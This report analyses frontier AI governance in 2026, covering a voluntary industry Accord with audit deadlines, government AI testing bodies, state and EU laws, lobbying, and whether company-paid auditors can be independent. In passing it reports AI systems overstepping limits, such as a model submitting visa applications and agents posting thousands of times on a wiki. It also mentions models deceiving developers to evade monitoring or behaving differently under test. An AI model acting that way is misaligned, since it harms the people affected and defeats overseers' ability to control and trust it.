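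Reactions varied even among people who welcomed the deal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the deal in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

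The second and fourth layers address real weaknesses. Most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 did not provide for internal auditors. A company that set up a competent checking team and let it report to independent directors would be better run than most of the industry was then, but outsiders would still have to rely on the company's word that it had done so.

### What the December deadlines leave open

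The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies met federal officials and agreed on the five commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What each company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, budget and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire, what they see and when they finish |
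| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How long the timeline runs |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How high the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | Whether the meeting happens on time |

The order of these dates is odd. A company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards to audit against. Its board committee may then meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due, before the company has had time to apply them. Hiring the auditors first could make sense if they help design the controls, but they would then be judging their own advice.

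The auditor's job is also unclear. In the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean anything from reading a yearly report to watching the models every day. The provision for the board committee has the weakest wording, since companies "will aim" to have it meet.

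Dates are still useful because on 1 January a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be news. But the journalist can't measure the auditor's work against the Accord, because the signatories have not agreed what a good audit would involve.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Accord's signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. An industry body for that purpose, the Frontier Model Forum, already exists. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Longterm Wiki lists its three jobs as identifying best practices, advancing safety research, and sharing information within the industry and with governments, academics and civil society.

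The Frontier Model Forum has a record of steady, fairly technical work. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the next month it began a series of reports on safety frameworks. It also gives research grants through an AI Safety Fund. In June 2026 it testified to a House subcommittee about AI security.

Some of the Forum's work would be hard to do elsewhere. A company that discovers a new way to trick models into giving weapons advice can use the Forum to warn its rivals privately, whereas a public warning would help attackers. But the Forum can't force companies to follow its advice, and its member companies decide which practices to call best. Regulators often copy industry standards into law, and if they copy these practices, the companies will have written much of the law.

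Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. No single set of voluntary rules therefore covers all the large American developers, let alone the Chinese ones.

### The government's testing unit

The federal government has its own AI testers, but they have had a difficult two years. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, Meyer (2025) relayed reports that the new Trump administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The reported cuts targeted workers on probation, including most of the institute's staff, and Meyer thought they might end the institute.

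The institute survived, but in June 2025 the administration dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for all AI.

An Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the head of NIST was filling in as director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that November. One director had lasted only days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised commitments worth seven times CAISI's annual budget in six months.

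CAISI has also stopped making its findings public. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from several unnamed people that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* credits the story to the Wall Street Journal and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. It says CAISI had produced more than 40 evaluations by then.

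The claim about who ordered the halt rests on anonymous sources, but the halt is well established. The Associated Press confirmed in November that CAISI had stopped publishing, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

The order came about a week after Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Under the executive order, companies can give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to their most capable hacking models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the executive order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

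Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August but kept it secret, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

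Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret, since a detailed report on how well a model breaks into power stations could help attackers. But they could publish the rules without the results. While both stay secret, the public learns about a tested model mainly from the company that sells it. The company can mention the government's test in its launch announcement, but if the test went badly, CAISI can't easily say so.

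The Associated Press also reports, citing two former officials, that the White House has asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the unit more money and attention. Both could happen, and it would be hard to tell with no published findings.

### The Super Intelligence Force

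Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

The Force acted within about a week. Anthropic had disclosed that its models interacted improperly with government websites, and in one case, according to the State Department, a model being tested submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force responded by telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately. The Force declared that this process "is not optional".

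Those words have no obvious legal basis. The Accord is voluntary, and the June order gives no power over launches. VandeHei and Allen call the statement a striking assertion of federal authority. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael still had to build the system companies would use to report.

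A company would still be unwise to ignore the Force. Ferguson's commission can issue subpoenas, Michael's department buys a lot of AI, and Trump has shown that he will single out companies that annoy him. This leverage may produce reports faster than a statute would. But it depends on what officials want at the time, and they might treat a company on good terms with the White House much more leniently than its rival.

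Companies also still control the first step, deciding whether something counts as an incident. In the summer, OpenAI thought its agents' 17,000 posts on an obscure wiki did not need separate disclosure. Until the Force publishes definitions and time limits, another company could make the same choice in good faith.

The Force has 120 days from its first meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) states that the report will cover threats to computer systems and vital infrastructure, biological dangers, technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". That last subject could lead to firmer rules, since the Accord itself states that turning its measures into law may eventually make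 sense.

### State laws and attempts to override them

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and is the main American law written for frontier AI. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send California summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which matters because most outside testing misses internal use. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

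Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts if this shows a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report a similar break-in.

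New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. It is modeled on California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

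California and Illinois regulate what companies write down and report, but let the companies decide whether to launch. Under California's SB 53, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework, but has no general power to challenge the framework as too weak. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, which checks whether the company has done what it promised.

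The companies and the White House have both tried to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must obey California's SB 53 unless Congress overrides it or a judge strikes it down.

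Their objection to state laws is partly reasonable. Fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and the expense would hurt a small developer more than Google. But a federal law that overrode the state laws and put little in their place would remove most of the binding duties American frontier developers now have.

Congress has more demanding proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated July 2026, provides for transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Under the bill, protection is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be strict or almost meaningless, depending on who estimates the benefits and risk, and the company will have the best data on both.

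### The European Union and Britain

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to fix, restrict or withdraw the model.

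Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

The Act's weak spots matter somewhat less for frontier models than for other AI. Rost criticises its reliance on providers to assess their own high-risk systems, and many member states were late to name national authorities. The Commission oversees general-purpose models, so they are supervised even in countries that have not named a regulator. Rost also reports complaints that the drafters of the code of practice gave industry better access than they gave civil society, and that outside groups lack the data to audit high-risk systems independently.

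European companies and American ones selling in Europe can still launch without asking permission. They choose their own risk thresholds, if they can defend them, and may either sign the code or show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign. The Commission's powers were only four months old in early December 2026, and a contested case against a large technology company usually takes years, so companies don't yet know how strict the AI Office will be.

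Britain has more expertise in AI oversight but much less law to support it. A minister set up its AI Security Institute without legislation, and companies can stop cooperating at any time. Rost notes that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access.

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others accepted Britain's newest voluntary arrangement, ten "Dumfries House Principles" for a human-centred approach to AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the talks began when King Charles invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland. A private foundation drafted the text. No government can directly enforce the promises a company makes by signing the Accord, joining the Forum and accepting the Dumfries principles.

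### Consumer law and the courts

Older laws may matter more than some new ones. The FTC can act against any business that deceives or unfairly harms consumers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. A company can negotiate over a subpoena or fight it in court, but it cannot simply decline it the way it can decline a request from CAISI.

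The FTC could even make the Accord somewhat enforceable. It has long pursued companies that broke their own privacy promises, on the theory that a false promise deceives customers. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had checked its models, the commission could probably bring a similar case. This also gives companies a reason to promise little, because the FTC has a harder time pursuing a company that never claimed its models were safe.

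State attorneys general have similar powers, and they use them for more than demanding evidence, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, alleging harm to children. Lawsuits like this can force a company to hand over internal messages that evaluators would not see, and a settlement can require changes without new legislation.

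Until somebody sues, though, the company makes every decision about the product. Cases also tend to follow harm that ordinary people can see and a court can measure. A prosecutor can show a jury a teenager's conversations with a chatbot, but would find it much harder to build a case around a model that might help someone make a pathogen next year.

### How voluntary commitments rate

Rost's April 2026 comparison rates six systems of oversight on six questions taken from political theory. Each rating is strong, adequate, strained or failing. The ratings for four of the systems are below.

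| Question | Voluntary commitments | UK institute | EU AI Act | US medical device rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: could the people affected accept the reasons given? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: can a forum question the company and impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility: can an outside body correct or halt the system? | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
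| Non-domination: can the people affected contest decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: does authority sit at the lowest level that works? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: does something else take over when one part fails? | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

Voluntary commitments fail on four questions, more than any other arrangement in the sample. On legitimacy, Rost objects that companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. Rost also objects that officials and executives negotiated the 2023 White House commitments without public debate. The commitments fail on non-domination because companies can rewrite their policies without consulting anyone who might get hurt. They fail on resilience because no outside body steps in if a company's safety governance breaks down or its key people leave, as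 happened at OpenAI in 2024.

The rating for corrigibility looks too generous. Rost asks whether an external body can correct or halt the system, and under voluntary commitments none can. He gives companies credit because they can modify their own models and have sometimes delayed releases, though he concedes that a reviewer could argue for "failing". Yet he gives the British institute the lower mark because it cannot correct or halt a system. If Rost applied the question consistently, voluntary commitments would fail on five of the six.

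Rost designed the framework himself, and he admits that his six cases can't show whether oversight is weak because frontier models are capable or because companies designed weak rules. A legislature can fix a weak rule, but it would have a harder time with a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour, since even if the company handed over every document, they would not reveal how the model acts when nobody is testing it.

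The Accord came five months after these ratings and would improve one or two of them. An outside auditor and an active board committee would give a company some backup if its safety team failed, which might raise the resilience rating from "failing" to "strained". Accountability could also improve a little, because independent directors can question managers and, at most companies, dismiss them. Dismissal is a weaker threat at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. The ratings for legitimacy and non-domination would probably not change, since six companies and a president agreed on the terms and the public has no way to challenge decisions made under them.

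### Who holds each task

Companies have lost the most control over information. A year earlier, no American state required a frontier developer to report an incident, and the European Commission could not yet enforce its demands for documents. Companies have lost much less control over standards, because even the binding laws mostly require a company to write a policy and let it choose the contents. In every case in the table, the company decides whether to launch, and only the EU has a clear legal way to reverse that decision afterwards on safety grounds.

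| Task | US federal government | California and New York | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Companies, under the Accord; the government's testing thresholds are secret | Companies write their own frameworks, which the law requires them to have | The Act and code set general duties; companies choose thresholds | Companies, with ten voluntary principles |
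| Getting information | Companies choose what to submit for testing; the FTC can subpoena | Companies must report serious incidents; New York's duty starts in January 2027 | The Commission can demand documents and test models | The institute tests what companies share |
| Judging it | Companies, their boards and their chosen auditors; security agencies, in secret | Companies first; attorneys general if they suspect a violation | Companies first, then the Commission | Companies, with advice from the institute |
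| Telling the public | Mostly companies, since CAISI stopped publishing | Companies, which must publish frameworks and release reports | Mostly companies; incident reports go to officials | Companies and the institute |
| Imposing consequences | The FTC, for deception or unfair harm; otherwise informal pressure | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | No power specific to frontier models |

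## Have safety groups lost influence?

AI safety groups have lost influence with the White House under President Trump, but by most other measures they ended 2026 stronger than they began it. They had more money and more allies in Congress, and the public had turned against much of the AI industry. However, a large part of the money came from Anthropic and its staff, so some of this gain in influence is a company's.

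A group has influence if officials or companies do something they would not have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so this section uses five indicators: access to officials, effects on laws, money, staff and public support. Effects on laws matter most, because money and staff are only ways of getting results, and the 2026 elections showed that spending a lot can achieve little.

### Lobbying

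Federal lobbying disclosures show that AI companies are spending more to influence policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

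The newer companies account for most of the growth in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google and Microsoft spent more than either, at about $6.5 million and $5 million, but roughly the same as in earlier years. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

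Companies also lobby harder when they expect new rules. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them meant to reduce harm, so some of the increase in lobbying may reflect the success of people who want regulation. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, was wrong when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

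OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on federal lobbying since the start of 2024, which is modest for companies of their size and roughly half of what METR raised in commitments in six months. The comparison is imperfect because METR spends its money on research, and the lobbying disclosures leave out advertising and state lobbying. Even so, lack of money no longer explains much about what the better-funded safety groups can and can't do.

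### An industry super PAC that stalled

Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network in AI, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

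CNBC reported during the primaries that 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won, but many of them were likely to win anyway. The Intercept found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Money spent on safe seats was not necessarily wasted, since those politicians may still remember who helped them.

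By mid-October the network was in trouble. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, an edition of the newsletter Transformer, that it had received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and another large donor, Ron Conway, reportedly regretted giving. Leading the Future had even spent $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Meanwhile, committees that favoured regulation were announcing new donations and spending more.

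Transformer's reporting had helped provoke the revolt at OpenAI, so it was not a neutral observer. But the November results mostly support its account. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it had picked, including the South Carolina Senate race, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million. It finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Hashim had expected no big late moves. The one in South Carolina was fairly big, but it failed.

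Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorted the spending by who paid for it and what they wanted.

| Network | Main sources of money | Aim | November results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost its three chosen competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier companies, backed by both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
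| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because nine of the ten losers were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The national swing can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but one race proves little. In Florida, Leading the Future's candidate, Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican whom Public First supported.

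Spending shifted towards the groups that want regulation. In late June, Fortune (2026) cited Transformer's figures of $22 million from committees opposed to strict rules and nearly $28 million from those in favour. By 6 November the totals were $27.9 million and $44.4 million, so between those dates the groups in favour spent almost three times as much as their opponents.

The industry's total may be too low, though. Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). With about $20 million left, it must have spent around $55 million, roughly twice the election spending on record. The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which may account for some of the difference. A watchdog group alleges that this routing broke disclosure rules.

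Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. That total includes donations from Anthropic, so it isn't a measure of spending against regulation.

### Who will be in Congress

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

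Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco is a clearer gain for safety groups. He introduced California's SB 53 and can now propose something similar in Washington. Public First had given $3 million to a super PAC that backed him.

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats also won control of Congress. They may hold hearings and issue subpoenas fairly quickly, but passing new laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future has pointed out in its own defence, and Trump can veto any that pass. Safety groups therefore need Republican allies, but most of the Republicans Public First backed lost.

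Safety groups have won state laws in California and New York, although both states dropped the toughest provisions before the bills became law. The groups still achieved considerably more than in 2024, when California's SB 1047 failed.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop its restructuring to demand documents from groups that had opposed the restructuring or campaigned for regulation. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

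OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether they had communicated with Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked The Midas Project, a small watchdog, for all its communications with journalists and others, The Decoder reported. Encode received one subpoena, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received another in early August (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). *More on OpenAI's Paranoid Lawfare Against Advocates of SB 53*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Calvin's account that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Legislators were still debating Encode's bill, SB 53, at the time.

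Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to its competitors. He pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit, and said that using a sheriff to deliver subpoenas was standard procedure. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only commented on how it fitted with other standards.

Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Encode's contacts with Musk, but weaker for the six groups that had taken no part in the case. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI needed a lawyer's messages to legislators about a state bill.

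Encode filed an objection and, Calvin says, OpenAI never replied. A magistrate judge also criticised how OpenAI gathered evidence for the Musk case more generally. SB 53 became law despite the subpoenas, but they took up the groups' time and left them with legal fees. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the group because of the news reports. Other small groups may have decided that criticising OpenAI wasn't worth the risk, but such groups would be very hard to identify.

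### The campaign against effective altruism

Much of the money for AI safety groups comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with time and money. Its followers have long supported malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and some now prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. In September 2026, after several industry leaders called for slower AI development, the Trump administration targeted the movement.

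The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax. A political adviser to Trump then wrote in a memo that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was one of its founders. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the memo circulated inside the White House.

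Months earlier, officials had discouraged a meeting between Trump and Amodei. One explained that "Dario's a little too weird". Amodei runs one of the world's most valuable companies and has denied being an effective altruist. A nonprofit with open ties to effective altruism could presumably expect a colder reception. Some of the hostility extends beyond Trump's allies. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

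The administration nevertheless adopted some of the safety movement's ideas. Five days after Axios reported on the memo, Trump signed the Accord, and in October his Super Intelligence Force began work on incident reporting. Evaluators and campaigners had asked for outside checks and incident reporting for years. But the Accord gives safety groups no say in what counts as a good audit. Safety groups seem to have lost access to the White House but kept some influence on its policy. The summer's break-ins probably did more to change officials' minds than any campaigner did.

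### Researchers and company pay

Companies can also weaken independent groups by hiring their staff. A frontier company can usually offer a skilled researcher far more money than a nonprofit can, and better access to models. The public evidence is mostly individual moves, and these go both ways. Holden Karnofsky moved from the nonprofit sector to Anthropic, while Miles Brundage left OpenAI and later founded a nonprofit. Such cases are too few to show which direction is more common, or whether nonprofits are losing their best people.

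Universities face a milder version of the same problem. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, describes scholars who draw high salaries from technology companies while publishing under a university's name. Companies also sponsor doctoral students and the main conferences on harm from algorithms. This funding gives many researchers a reason to avoid certain subjects, even though it doesn't require them to change their conclusions.

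However, joining a company does not always end a researcher's influence on policy. OpenAI's employees cost Leading the Future $25 million by objecting to Brockman's gift. No outside group could have done this as easily. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, has raised $11.7 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher was among the donors who helped safety advocates spend $48 million on the elections.

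Staff have this power because companies need them and would struggle to replace them. If AI agents take over much of the research, as Anthropic and OpenAI expect, an employee's threat to leave will worry managers less.

### What the capture study counted

Birhane and colleagues, including researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the University of Edinburgh, offer the most systematic evidence that companies are gaining influence over AI rules. They drew on earlier research and press reports to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The mechanisms range from lobbying and private meetings with regulators to ignoring existing law.

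The researchers then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. They used 25 of the articles to check that the list worked and the other 75, all from Reuters, to see which mechanisms were most common. The most frequent categories were influence over public debate and what the study calls "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Companies and officials most often justified their conduct by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, or that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

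This is a useful catalogue of methods, but it can't show whether safety groups have lost influence. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They also did not compare one year with another. A count from news stories also partly reflects what journalists choose to cover.

A method of influencing policy can appear often in the news and still achieve little. The study cites the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman as part of the industry's campaign against regulation, but that super PAC later lost its most important races.

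The study's European examples are more worrying because they concern the rules themselves. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that drafters weakened the EU's code of practice at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. They also cite reports that the European Commission took up the industry's call to simplify the AI Act before it was fully in force. Groups concerned with discrimination and privacy seem to have lost more in those negotiations than groups concerned with catastrophic risk, since the code still covers severe accidents and cyberattacks at length.

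### What the public wants

Public opinion has moved against the industry. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, and 56% said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building data centres in their area. In a British survey cited by Birhane and colleagues, 72% said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI.

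It is unclear how many seats this decided. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note that more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Their caution is convincing because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which has good reason to claim credit for the result.

Many of these voters also have different goals from the safety groups. People who oppose data centres mostly mention the environment and their quality of life. A company could satisfy many of them by building elsewhere and paying for its own electricity, but that wouldn't help METR find out whether a model evades its monitors. A campaigner can still use the public's distrust to win votes for a safety bill, as Guardrails Alliance is trying to do. But a legislator who wants to please these voters could restrict data centres without regulating frontier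 models.

### How much of the gain is Anthropic's?

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First's committees. All the committees that favour regulation reported spending $44.4 million in total. Some of the gift will have gone to other things, but without it the supporters of regulation might well have spent less than their opponents. Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers also gave to Public First's committees.

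A company may fund a cause out of conviction, and Anthropic did support SB 53 when it could have stayed silent. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons, since strict rules could hurt smaller rivals more and it sells itself partly on its reputation for caution. Its employees often own shares, so their personal donations are not entirely separate from the company's interests.

Public First opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws without an adequate replacement standard. Many independent groups share that position, and Anthropic's donation strengthens it. If Anthropic opposed a proposal to let a regulator delay its next model, Public First would face a much harder choice between the proposal and its largest known donor, and candidates who hoped for its support would notice. The money has made regulation more likely, but it has also given one frontier company a lot of influence over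 which regulation its allies ask for.

Some of the gains do not depend on Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together drew on unions, tech workers and Democratic donors. Local residents fought the data centres, and Encode and its partners were campaigning for state laws before Public First existed.

### Which groups gained and which lost

Campaigners who can mobilise voters or threaten a politician's career gained the most influence. They have shown candidates that taking AI industry money is risky, and even OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that such spending was clearly not working. But they now look more like part of the Democratic coalition, which will not help them with a Republican president.

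The leading evaluators also gained influence. METR has more money and far better access to companies, but the companies set the terms of that access. Smaller evaluators without METR's reputation probably gained much less. Evaluators have also lost a potential public ally in Washington, because the government's testers no longer publish their findings.

Policy groups with ties to effective altruism lost most of their standing at the White House, though they may recover some of it in the new Congress. Small watchdogs like the Midas Project are worse off because a single subpoena can threaten their insurance and no rich company supports them. According to Gage, groups that work on discrimination and privacy had no super PAC in the elections. They also lost influence in Europe, where they once had the most reason to expect strong rules.

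## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the company be independent?

Six AI companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire the outside auditors they promised in the Accord. Each company will choose its own auditor and usually pay for the audit. Most financial audits work this way, so the arrangement can't be worthless. But an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it, and the best evidence from other industries suggests that many do.

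### How a company can influence an honest auditor

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company with the model L5, sets aside $1 million for an audit. Nobody offers or takes a bribe. Larkfield can still influence the result in five ways:

1. Choice. Larkfield talks to several audit firms and picks the one it likes best.
2. Scope and timing. It asks for an audit of the version of L5 on sale, leaving out the less restricted version its own staff use, and allows three weeks just before the launch.
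3. Access. The auditor asks for training records and gets a summary.
4. Publication. The contract lets Larkfield approve the report, so an awkward paragraph can disappear or arrive months late.
5. Renewal. Larkfield can hire somebody else next year, and the auditor knows it.

Just letting a company choose its auditor can mislead the public, even if every auditor gives its sincere opinion. Five honest firms might disagree about how to judge a model like L5, each with a 30% chance of approving it. If Larkfield had to use one picked at random, it would have a 30% chance of passing. If it could sound out all five and hire one that seemed likely to approve, its chance would rise to 83%, because it would fail only if all five objected. The effect would be smaller if the firms used similar tests and tended to agree.

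The risk of losing the client matters most to an auditor with few others. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees. A specialist in frontier AI would struggle to stay below those thresholds, because even if it audited all six of the Accord's signatories for equal fees, each would supply about 17% of its income.

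### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

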